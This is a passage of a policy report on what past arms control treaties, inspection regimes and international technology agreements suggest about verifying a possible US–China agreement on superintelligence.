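Employees may know about violations that no instrument would detect. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. A state would therefore try to use a small, loyal staff, which may become easier if AI systems take over more of the research. Inspectors could also interview staff, but people can lie, and better lie detectors could be abused.

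No single check has to be reliable if states combine several. Three independent checks that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together catch it 87.5% of the time, more than the 75% needed in the earlier example. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: features inside chips, network monitors, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Some layers could still fail together, because a state that picked only loyal staff would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could evade the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress.

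### What nuclear inspections suggest

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined whether nuclear inspections are a useful guide for AI, and found that states had accepted intrusions similar to those AI inspections might require. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the superpowers also disclosed the bases that held their nuclear weapons. The strongest inspection system for each of the three main types of nuclear agreement has had no known major failure. Some earlier systems did fail, mostly because inspectors concentrated on declared sites and missed secret ones.

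This record is encouraging but thin. It includes only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and undiscovered violations would not appear in it. Baker's conclusion that AI inspections would be about as manageable as nuclear ones also depends on two conditions. Researchers would first have to develop secure and private ways to inspect chips, and states would have to start with a limited system that they could expand, just as all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones.

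States would also have to decide who inspects. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties among more states, international bodies provided the inspectors almost half the time. A pact between the United States and China would therefore probably start with American and Chinese inspectors, who have the most reason to notice the other country's secrets.

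Coe and Vaynman think a neutral body could in principle avoid the trade-off by telling each side only whether the other had complied. But keeping such a body neutral is difficult, as the CIA's infiltration of international inspections in Iraq shows. A neutral body for AI might also struggle to pay enough to attract people who can recognise a disguised training run. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The same researchers want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, because governments rarely formally accuse a state that has a powerful protector.

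### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley warned in August 2026 that, in AI inspections, "the signal and the secret travel together". He imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. To check a declaration, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

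He fears that better analysis will make this worse. Monthly totals of chip use look harmless, but an AI system that combined them with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers might work out when a laboratory would finish its next model. A government can't know what future systems will extract from the data it hands over today. It may therefore hand over less, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Critics in the rival country then demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying.

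Daley shows only that this could happen. In the earlier example, better analysis would help State A reach 75% detection with fewer inspections, but also learn more from each one. A deal would become less likely only if A's knowledge of B's weaknesses grew faster than its ability to catch cheating.

Engineers can reduce the danger by building equipment that never collects the secret. The Cold War missile sensor worked this way, and so would a limit on the links between groups of chips. Baker and colleagues would also check only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and use secure hardware to analyse sensitive data confidentially. Daley argues that an inspected state should also be able to confirm what monitors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that reduced leaks in six narrow tasks, but says nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a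 hostile state.

Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, think a treaty on superintelligence would be so valuable that states would accept a fairly high risk of exposing secrets, and that verification could be far from perfect. How reliable verification must be depends on the payoffs. In one earlier example, a government needed to be only 11% sure that its rival was holding back, while in another it needed to be 90% sure. Checks that left it 80% sure would be more than enough in the first case but too weak in the second.

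Experts can estimate how much cheating a verification system would miss, but governments have to decide how much they can tolerate. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly treat every conceivable way to cheat as proof that the agreement can't be verified.

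Daley therefore wants laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists to test the methods jointly before governments settle their positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for a full nuclear test ban. AI is changing too quickly for such a long process, so he proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially and without a treaty.

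## What weapons treaties show

Weapons treaties have ranged from having no inspections to letting inspectors live beside a rival's missile factory. Arms control agreements are fairly rare. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her count is broad and includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. The table lists the agreements and proposals most relevant to AI.

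| Agreement | What it limited | How parties checked | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | All nuclear weapons | An international authority would have run the dangerous plants | The Soviet Union rejected it |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968** | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | International inspectors | In force |
| **Interim Agreement, 1972** | Missile launchers | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
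| **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972** | Missile defences | Satellites | The United States left in 2002 |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | All biological weapons | No inspections | In force |
| **INF Treaty, 1987** | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Mutual inspections until 2001 | The United States left in 2019 |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993** | All chemical weapons | International inspectors | In force |
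| **New START, 2010** | Long-range nuclear forces | Mutual inspections until 2020 | Expired in February 2026 |

### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

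The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of American bombs before controls. It also refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet support the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The order mattered because each proposal would have left one side exposed until the other acted. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. A treaty to stop superintelligence would avoid part of this problem, because no state has a superintelligence to give up. But the United States would still have more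 chips and China would have to admit inspectors, so the two would probably argue about who should act first.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was easier for the superpowers because it mainly restricted other countries. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and neither superpower wanted that. The treaty let the five states that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons, but gave them a loosely worded duty to negotiate disarmament. All other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track these countries' nuclear material and aim to notice in time if a state diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb.

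Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason, since American promises of protection also persuaded allies such as West Germany and Japan to do without a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Iraq secretly worked on a bomb in the 1980s while inspectors checked its declared sites, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) points out that North Korea's exit did not set off a rush by other states to get the bomb.

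This is a fairly hopeful precedent for an American and Chinese agreement to keep other countries from getting superintelligence. It is a weaker guide to whether the two would restrain themselves, because the nuclear powers kept improving their own arsenals after 1968.

### The agreements of 1972

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed an Interim Agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. On land, the United States could keep 1,054 and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The United States accepted a lower number partly because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, which the agreement allowed. A country with 1,000 single-warhead missiles could go to 3,000 warheads without building another launcher. Both sides added warheads throughout the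 1970s, so the freeze redirected the competition as much as it slowed it. A cap on training could have a similar effect on AI if developers put their effort into whatever the cap left out.

The two leaders also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how officials who disagreed about the weapon came to support the same limit. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird proposed a system with a dozen sites. The Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest, so he backed a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress would allow the United States. Officials at the State Department wanted the same treaty because they thought missile defences would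 weaken deterrence.

When Congress later seemed more willing to pay, the Defense Department asked for four American sites for every Soviet one. Nixon decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers. But Laird's side won the right to continue research and a clause letting either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake.

The treaty therefore partly recorded a limit that American politics had already set, and the United States shut down its only site in 1976. But the treaty also limited Soviet defences, and it lasted for 30 years. An AI agreement could attract a similar coalition of officials who fear a loss of control and others who hope to hold back a rival. It might break up if the second group decided that the rival was no longer a threat, or that their own country could win.

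### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It was the first agreement to reduce the superpowers' nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. To reach the same total of zero, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the 846 the United States destroyed (State Department, *Fact Sheet*, 2001).

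Inspectors began by visiting every declared site, 31 in the United States and 133 in the Soviet Union. Over the next 13 years, each side could make 185 surprise visits, starting at 20 a year and falling to 15 and then 10. Up to 30 inspectors could also stay permanently at one missile plant in each country. In total, including visits to watch the missiles being destroyed, the United States carried out 851 inspections and the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540.

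The inspections ended in 2001, although the ban had no end date. The United States accused Russia of breaking the ban in 2014 and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Because the inspections had already stopped, this failure shows the danger of checking only while old weapons are being destroyed, not that the inspections were too weak. Meanwhile China, which had never joined, had built many missiles of the banned types, making the treaty less attractive to the United States. A two-country agreement on AI could weaken in the same way if a third country caught up.

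### New START and its expiry

New START was the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Each could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead, even though it could carry several.

The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how inspectors checked warhead counts. The host declared how many warheads were on each missile at a base, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted for themselves. They could do this up to ten times a year. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on a quarter of the missiles at every base. One check would have a 25% chance of finding them, and ten checks would have a 94% chance. Inspectors could therefore probably detect cheating on this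 scale without seeing every missile or the design of any warhead.

By February 2023 the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections, all of them before the pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that from 2021 the two sides discussed restarting inspections, until Russia banned them at its sites in August 2022. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty and stopped sending data. The United States then withheld its own.

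Intelligence could make up for some of the loss. The State Department was highly confident that Russia did not go far above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Putin had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Trump first called the offer a "good idea" but never formally replied, and later said he wanted a better treaty. Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

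The Trump administration also wanted to include China, which refused. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Nuclear Arms and Ending Wars in Iran and Ukraine Top the Agenda*. An equal limit at New START's level would let China keep building, while a freeze would leave it permanently behind. Inequality between rivals also makes an AI treaty difficult, but in nuclear talks China has the stronger reason to refuse.

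Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this "useful but woefully insufficient". Their countries, along with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control, and there are still no negotiations.

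New START may have mattered more as a source of information than as a limit. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, writes that both countries reached the agreed numbers by early 2018 and were comfortable staying there. If so, the treaty put in writing a pause that both already wanted, and its inspections and data mainly reassured each side that the pause was holding.

### Biological and chemical weapons

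Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought germs were unreliable weapons and that the country could rely on its nuclear arsenal to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore confirmed a decision the United States had already made. The convention bans the weapons completely but has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

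The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. Tens of thousands of people worked on it. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the treaty, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching cheats.

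The Chemical Weapons Convention followed the end of the Cold War and Iraq's gas attacks of the 1980s. Members had to destroy their stockpiles under inspection, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. The convention also covers private industry, because many chemicals have both civilian and military uses. One ingredient of mustard gas, for example, is used to make ink. Companies must report certain chemicals above set quantities, and in a normal year inspectors visit about 240 industrial sites. A company may cover equipment or turn off computer screens to protect its secrets, but it must then show in another way that it is not making weapons.

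The convention also rewards membership, since members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members. American chemical companies, which would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out, helped persuade the Senate to approve it in 1997. This is a real-world example of the trade incentive Barrett and Dannenberg describe.

The system has failed at times. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but later used chemical weapons again. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, yet none has ever done so. Egel and Vaynman observe that Syria's violations did not lead many others to break the rules. A treaty can therefore be useful even if one member cheats, as long as that member can't overpower everyone else.

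#### Which one AI resembles

*Training a model* looks more like making chemicals. Private companies do both at large sites with specialised supplies, and inspectors could check quantities of computing power much as they check quantities of chemicals. The rules that let chemical companies hide equipment from inspectors could also suit data centres.

Copying and running a model looks more like biology, where someone can grow a large amount of bacteria from a small stolen sample. A thief can likewise duplicate a stolen model, and neither theft necessarily leaves the owner with visibly less. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) also compares autonomous weapons with biological ones, since developers can turn civilian work into either.

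The chemical convention is therefore the better model for controlling AI before and during training, while the biological one is a warning about what happens afterwards. But even the chemical comparison is optimistic in two ways. Members first added a chemical to the most dangerous category in 2019, a year after the Novichok poisonings in England, whereas limits on AI training would probably need updating every year or two. The great powers also had little need for chemical weapons by 1993 because they had nuclear ones. The United States and China consider advanced AI important to their future strength, so they would be less willing to let inspectors into AI companies than into pesticide plants.

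### Why rivals signed when they did

Crises have sometimes led to agreements. Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. But these were modest steps, and no comparable crisis came just before the agreements of 1972 or New START. The war scare of 1983 came four years before the INF Treaty, and the Soviet Union changed leaders twice in between. A serious AI accident might therefore lead governments to agree to warn each other, as the new US–China incident channel is meant to let them do, without leading them to agree to stop.

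Parity, or rough equality between the two sides, fits New START and the 1972 agreements. It doesn't explain the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which openly favours five states, or the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Parity seems to help most when rivals limit the main weapons they would use against each other.

Vaynman stresses political change inside the rival state. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Both sides had reason to think the other might have changed, but neither could be sure. Vaynman thinks this uncertainty probably made the treaty possible.

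For example, suppose an agreement is worth 4 to a state if its rival complies and −6 if the rival cheats. Having no agreement is worth 0. Inspections lower the state's payoff by 1, but they also reduce the harm from cheating to 1 because the state can respond in time.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Agreement without inspections | Agreement with inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
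| **90%** | −5 | −1.5 | No agreement |
| **50%** | −1 | 0.5 | Agreement with inspections |
| **10%** | 3 | 2.5 | Agreement without inspections |

A state that is almost sure its rival will cheat has no reason to sign an agreement. If an upheaval in the rival country makes cheating seem less likely, an agreement with strong inspections becomes worth the risk. Vaynman also describes how states that trust each other may manage without a written agreement, then sign one with light reporting rules when a political change makes them less confident in each other.

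On this theory, a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could create an opportunity for an AI agreement even if relations were still poor. But political changes are common and arms control is rare, so a change can't be enough by itself. A change of leadership can also end agreements, as when the United States left the INF Treaty and the Iran nuclear agreement under a president who had not negotiated either.

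Rivals don't need good relations to sign a treaty. Egel and Vaynman note that the superpowers signed some agreements in calm periods, including those of 1972, and others, such as the INF Treaty, when relations were tense. Cheating did not always prevent a new treaty either. The Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987, but it did not deal with the complaint about its large radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated the ABM Treaty, until 1989.

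### What the counts of treaties show

Two analyses from 2026 use a database of arms control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Participants in a two-day research event wrote both, so their results are preliminary. Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 by type of oversight. Nearly 40% had none. Others relied only on states consulting each other or reporting on themselves, and the strongest group had inspections or other outside checks. States signed 17 agreements of the strongest kind in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

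The researchers conclude that strong verification needs "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". The claim about vulnerability is plausible, but the counts don't measure trust, and Egel and Vaynman argue that states need only expect to benefit. The sharp fall in the counts after the 1990s may exaggerate the decline. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention continued in the 2000s, and states had less need for a new treaty where an old one was working. The end of New START is a stronger sign of decline because nothing replaced it.

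The second analysis, *Trust but Quantify* by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how demanding their checks were. The score depends most on the number of kinds of check and how much inspectors could see. It also takes into account who inspected, whether a state could refuse or delay an inspection, whether the agreement provided for satellites and similar means, and how much of a weapon's life the checks covered.

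| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| **START I** | 58.69 |
| **New START** | 56.84 |
| **INF Treaty** | 53.74 |
| **Iran nuclear agreement** | 48.82 |
| **Open Skies Treaty** | 36.47 |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | 18.82 |
| **Antarctic Treaty** | 17.35 |
| **Seabed Treaty** | 13.82 |

On average, agreements about more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher, but the Biological Weapons Convention shows that this pattern is weak. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better. The three highest scores went to agreements between Washington and Moscow, where each side could demand as much access as it gave. The Iran agreement doesn't fit this explanation, since only Iran had to open its nuclear sites, in return for sanctions relief. A state can therefore accept intrusive inspections without getting the same access to its rival if it gets something else it wants.

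The scores measure the treaties' written terms, not how well they worked. New START scores 56.84 even though nobody carried out inspections in its last six years. An AI treaty with excellent written rules could fail in the same way if relations between its parties broke down for unrelated reasons, as those between the US and Russia did over Ukraine.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues suggest that willing states go ahead without the great powers. They cite the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 111 states signed after negotiators set a two-year deadline and allowed votes instead of requiring consensus. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, and Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons. This approach might make some uses of autonomous weapons less acceptable. But without the United States and China, it would do little to limit the training of superintelligence.

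### Whether the treaties slowed the competition

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, says a series of treaties made the reductions easier. The end of the Cold War was probably the bigger cause, because it removed much of the reason for having so many weapons. In 1991 the first President Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or any inspections.

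Some of the treaties changed more than others. The INF Treaty removed missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union had recently deployed, and the Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to destroy their entire stockpiles. The Interim Agreement let both countries keep adding warheads, and the Biological Weapons Convention mainly restrained the United States, which had already ended its biological weapons program.

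Successful weapons treaties can be a misleading guide to AI. They mostly limited weapons that states had already built in large numbers, so negotiators knew what the weapons could do and a small violation was tolerable. Governments have also banned some weapons in advance. The Seabed Treaty, for instance, bans placing nuclear weapons on the seabed, but it needed little verification because few governments had much interest in doing so. Superintelligence has not been developed yet and could be decisive. The Baruch Plan, which failed, is a closer parallel because it was proposed before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

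Lists of signed treaties also leave out failed negotiations, so they make agreement look more common than it is. Undiscovered cheating can mislead too. Until Pasechnik defected, an observer could easily have overestimated the biological convention's success.

### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Rivals may be able to make each other's weapons safer even when they can't agree to limit them. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares four occasions when the United States shared or withheld technology for preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions. The United States shared basic methods with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and more complex ones with Russia from 1994 to 2007. It withheld complex methods from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after 2001.

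The best-known technology is an electronic lock that prevents anyone from firing a weapon without the right code. In 1962 an American defence official described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would copy it. Knowing that such locks were useful was enough for the Soviet Union to design its own. The United States gained from this because a Soviet officer who launched without permission could have started a war.

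More advanced systems are harder to share because they have to fit the design of the weapon. If American engineers helped to install one, they might learn how to disable a foreign warhead, and the foreign engineers might learn how American warheads work. Ding argues that scientists on both sides must first build trust so that they can pass on practical knowledge without revealing such secrets. American and Russian weapons laboratories built this kind of trust in the 1990s. Exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories were more limited and ended after American politicians accused China of stealing warhead designs.

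Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that the United States and China were eager to work together after the political opening of the early 1970s, even though the United States was far ahead. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing. Official cooperation has since broken down, but NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts from both countries to the centre for talks in July 2026.

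Ding's four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and Russia's unusually good relations with the United States in the 1990s may have mattered as much as trust between scientists. Still, his distinction is useful for AI. A method for testing whether a model obeys its operators could be as easy to publish as the idea of a coded lock, but helping to apply it to a particular Chinese model might require access to that model. A safety method that also made models more capable would help a rival to compete. American and Chinese laboratories could therefore begin by sharing general methods that reveal little about their own systems, and build the working relationships needed for more sensitive help.

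## What agreements on networked and traded technologies show

Weapons treaties limit things that countries want mainly for use against each other. Countries also want AI for trade, medicine and office work, so agreements on other traded technologies may be a better guide to some of the bargains they could make. The telegraph union of 1865 and mobile phone standards let networks connect across borders. The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Western allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, and dozens of countries now do so through the Wassenaar Arrangement.

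| Agreement | What members gained | What outsiders lost | Whether cheating paid | What hostility did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Telegraph union, 1865** | Cheaper and faster messages abroad | A vote, but seldom the connection | Rarely in peacetime | Wars cut the lines, but the union survived |
| **Montreal Protocol, 1987** | A safer ozone layer, and money for poorer states | Trade in the chemicals and some products | For some companies | Rivals stayed in |
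| **Mobile standards, since the 1990s** | Phones and equipment that work in many countries | Cheap equipment and a wide choice of phones | There was little to gain | Governments banned a supplier but kept the standard |
| **CoCom, 1949, and Wassenaar, 1996** | A joint barrier against dangerous exports | Under CoCom, access to advanced technology | Often, for exporters | CoCom depended on a common enemy, and Russia can block decisions in Wassenaar |

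### The telegraph union

Early telegraph lines stopped at national borders, where clerks passed each message across by hand. In 1848, Prussia needed fifteen agreements with other German states just to connect Berlin to the Prussian frontier (Meyer, 1946, *L'Union internationale des télécommunications et son Bureau*). Two regional unions formed in the 1850s, one led by Austria and Prussia and the other by France and its neighbours. Some countries signed agreements across the divide, and by 1858 the two sets of rules were almost the same. As in the earlier example of ten states and a common standard, the split did not last, because members of each union wanted to exchange messages with members of the other.

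Twenty states signed a single telegraph convention in Paris in May 1865. Separate agreements between every pair of them would have numbered 190. The convention made Morse equipment the common system and set prices for foreign telegrams in French francs. *The 1865 International Telegraph Conference*, a history by the ITU, the successor to the union the convention created, notes that Denmark signed alongside Prussia and Austria, which had been at war with it the year before. Prussia and Austria fought each other in 1866, within months of the convention taking effect, and the union survived.

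Countries outside the union lost little. Britain missed the Paris conference because private companies ran its telegraphs, but the delegates expected those companies to follow the rules anyway. Britain joined in 1871, after the state took over the telegraphs. According to *The International Telecommunications Union* (Codding, 1995), the United States never joined because its government said it had no authority over private telegraph companies. The union therefore grew without penalizing countries that stayed out, because connection was valuable.

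In 1865 governments rejected a permanent secretariat for the International Telegraph Union because they feared that France would control it. Three years later they put one in neutral Switzerland. A government asked to join an AI organisation based in Shanghai, or to rely on a testing centre in Washington, might also worry that the host country would control it.

In peacetime, a country had little to gain from breaking the rules, since insisting on its own system would mostly have cut it off from the others. The rules also left governments free to act as they would most want to in a war. Under the 1875 version, translated in *International Telegraph Convention*, a government could stop any private telegram that seemed dangerous to its security. It could also suspend the whole service for as long as it liked, provided it told the other members at once. A separate 1884 convention protected undersea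 cables, but not from countries at war.

Britain used this freedom in August 1914. The BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One* describes how a British ship cut almost all of Germany's communications with the outside world the day after Britain declared war. The Germans had to send messages over lines that Britain could tap, and British censors handled 80 million messages during the war. Neutral countries suffered too. The American company Western Union complained about censorship on the Atlantic cables, and a British reply is among the US State Department's papers (1914). Britain used its position in the network to watch some traffic and shut out the rest, an early example of both powers that Farrell and Newman describe.

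The union recovered slowly. Members had planned to meet in Paris in 1915 but did not do so until 1925, and Meyer reports that difficult talks on reopening direct telegraph links lasted until late 1924. During the Second World War, Italy postponed a conference planned for 1942. Yet in 1944 the telegraph administrations of Germany, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union still helped to pay for the union's office. The payments suggest that enemies expected to need the union after the war, but do not show that they were exchanging telegrams.

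Radio was harder to share because stations on the same frequency can interfere with each other. Codding writes that the winners of the Second World War took over the losers' frequencies. In 1947 members tried to draw up a new list that would meet every country's present and future needs, but they asked for more frequencies than were available, and the Soviet Union refused to cooperate. They eventually gave up. A network effect helps states agree on a common code, but not divide something scarce. Governments would have the same difficulty if they tried to share out a fixed amount of computing power for AI.

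A dominant company can also resist connecting with its rivals. The Marconi company, which pioneered radio, forbade its operators to communicate with anyone who used another firm's equipment. This made Marconi sets more attractive to ship owners, who wanted to reach as many stations as possible, but it meant that a ship in distress might get no answer from a nearby ship. Governments first met about the problem in 1903 and ended the practice only in 1912. An AI company with many more customers than its rivals could have a similar reason to oppose a common standard.

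### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 scientists proposed that CFCs might destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. According to a 1997 OECD paper, the United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. British researchers found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

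The original limits were modest. Richer members had to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998. As evidence of the damage grew and substitutes improved, members agreed in 1990 to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 moved the date to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. A fund created in 1990 helps them pay for the change and has provided more than $4 billion.

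The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. This meant that early members would not have to act alone, as with the threshold clause in Barrett and Dannenberg's model. According to *An International Climate Success Story*, published by the Climate Leadership Council, an advocacy group, the first 46 countries to ratify included all the major producers. Every country recognised by the United Nations had joined by 2009.

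Members also had to stop trading in CFCs with non-members. Duncan Brack, who studied these rules, explains that members had three years to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then another year to ban imports of those products from non-members. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by proving that it kept to the limits, so the trade ban gave states a reason to comply even if they didn't want to join.

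It is hard to tell how much difference the ban made. As Barrett notes, members never had to impose it, which could mean the threat worked or that few countries wanted to stay out anyway. The negotiators disagreed about its purpose. Some told Brack they mainly wanted more countries to join, while others mainly wanted to stop factories from moving to countries without limits.

The United States, the largest producer of CFCs, had good reasons to act without any threat. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. On these figures, restraint was its best choice whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. DuPont, the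 world's largest CFC manufacturer, also expected to sell the substitutes, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

Money seems to have mattered more than the trade ban for the largest poor countries. China and India stayed out even though the ban was already in the text. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members agreed to create the fund. The ban may have had more influence on smaller economies that depended on exports. Taiwan, for example, could not join because it is not a member of the United Nations, but it followed the limits anyway.

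Later evidence on trade is mixed. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) finds that countries that opened up to trade ratified amendments to the protocol faster. This fits the idea that countries with more trade to lose are more cooperative, but governments that favour trade agreements may also favour international agreements in general. New regional trade agreements also led countries to use more ozone-depleting chemicals relative to their limits, unless the agreements included rules against this. Overall, the substitutes and the interests of the main producers probably explain why the protocol began, and the fund and the trade ban help explain why almost no country stayed out.

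The results are clearer than the causes. According to UN figures, countries have cut their use of ozone-depleting substances by about 98% since 1990. The ozone layer is recovering, but scientists don't expect it to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world until about 2040, because CFCs already in the air take decades to break down.

Some companies still cheated. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose after 2012, and scientists traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government then cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell. Scientists could detect the violation without entering a Chinese factory because air carries the chemical to measuring stations in other countries, but a secret AI training run leaves no such trace.

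The protocol has also survived worsening relations between its most powerful members. In 2016 its members agreed to limit hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but contribute to global warming. China accepted the new limits in 2021 and the United States in 2022, when the two were already competing over chips.

### Mobile telephone standards

A mobile phone must use the same technical rules as the network it connects to, which gives mobile standards a strong network effect. Marukawa (2014) attributes past "standards wars", such as the one between two types of videocassette recorder, partly to network effects, but argues that these contests are becoming less important. The history of three generations of mobile networks largely supports this argument.

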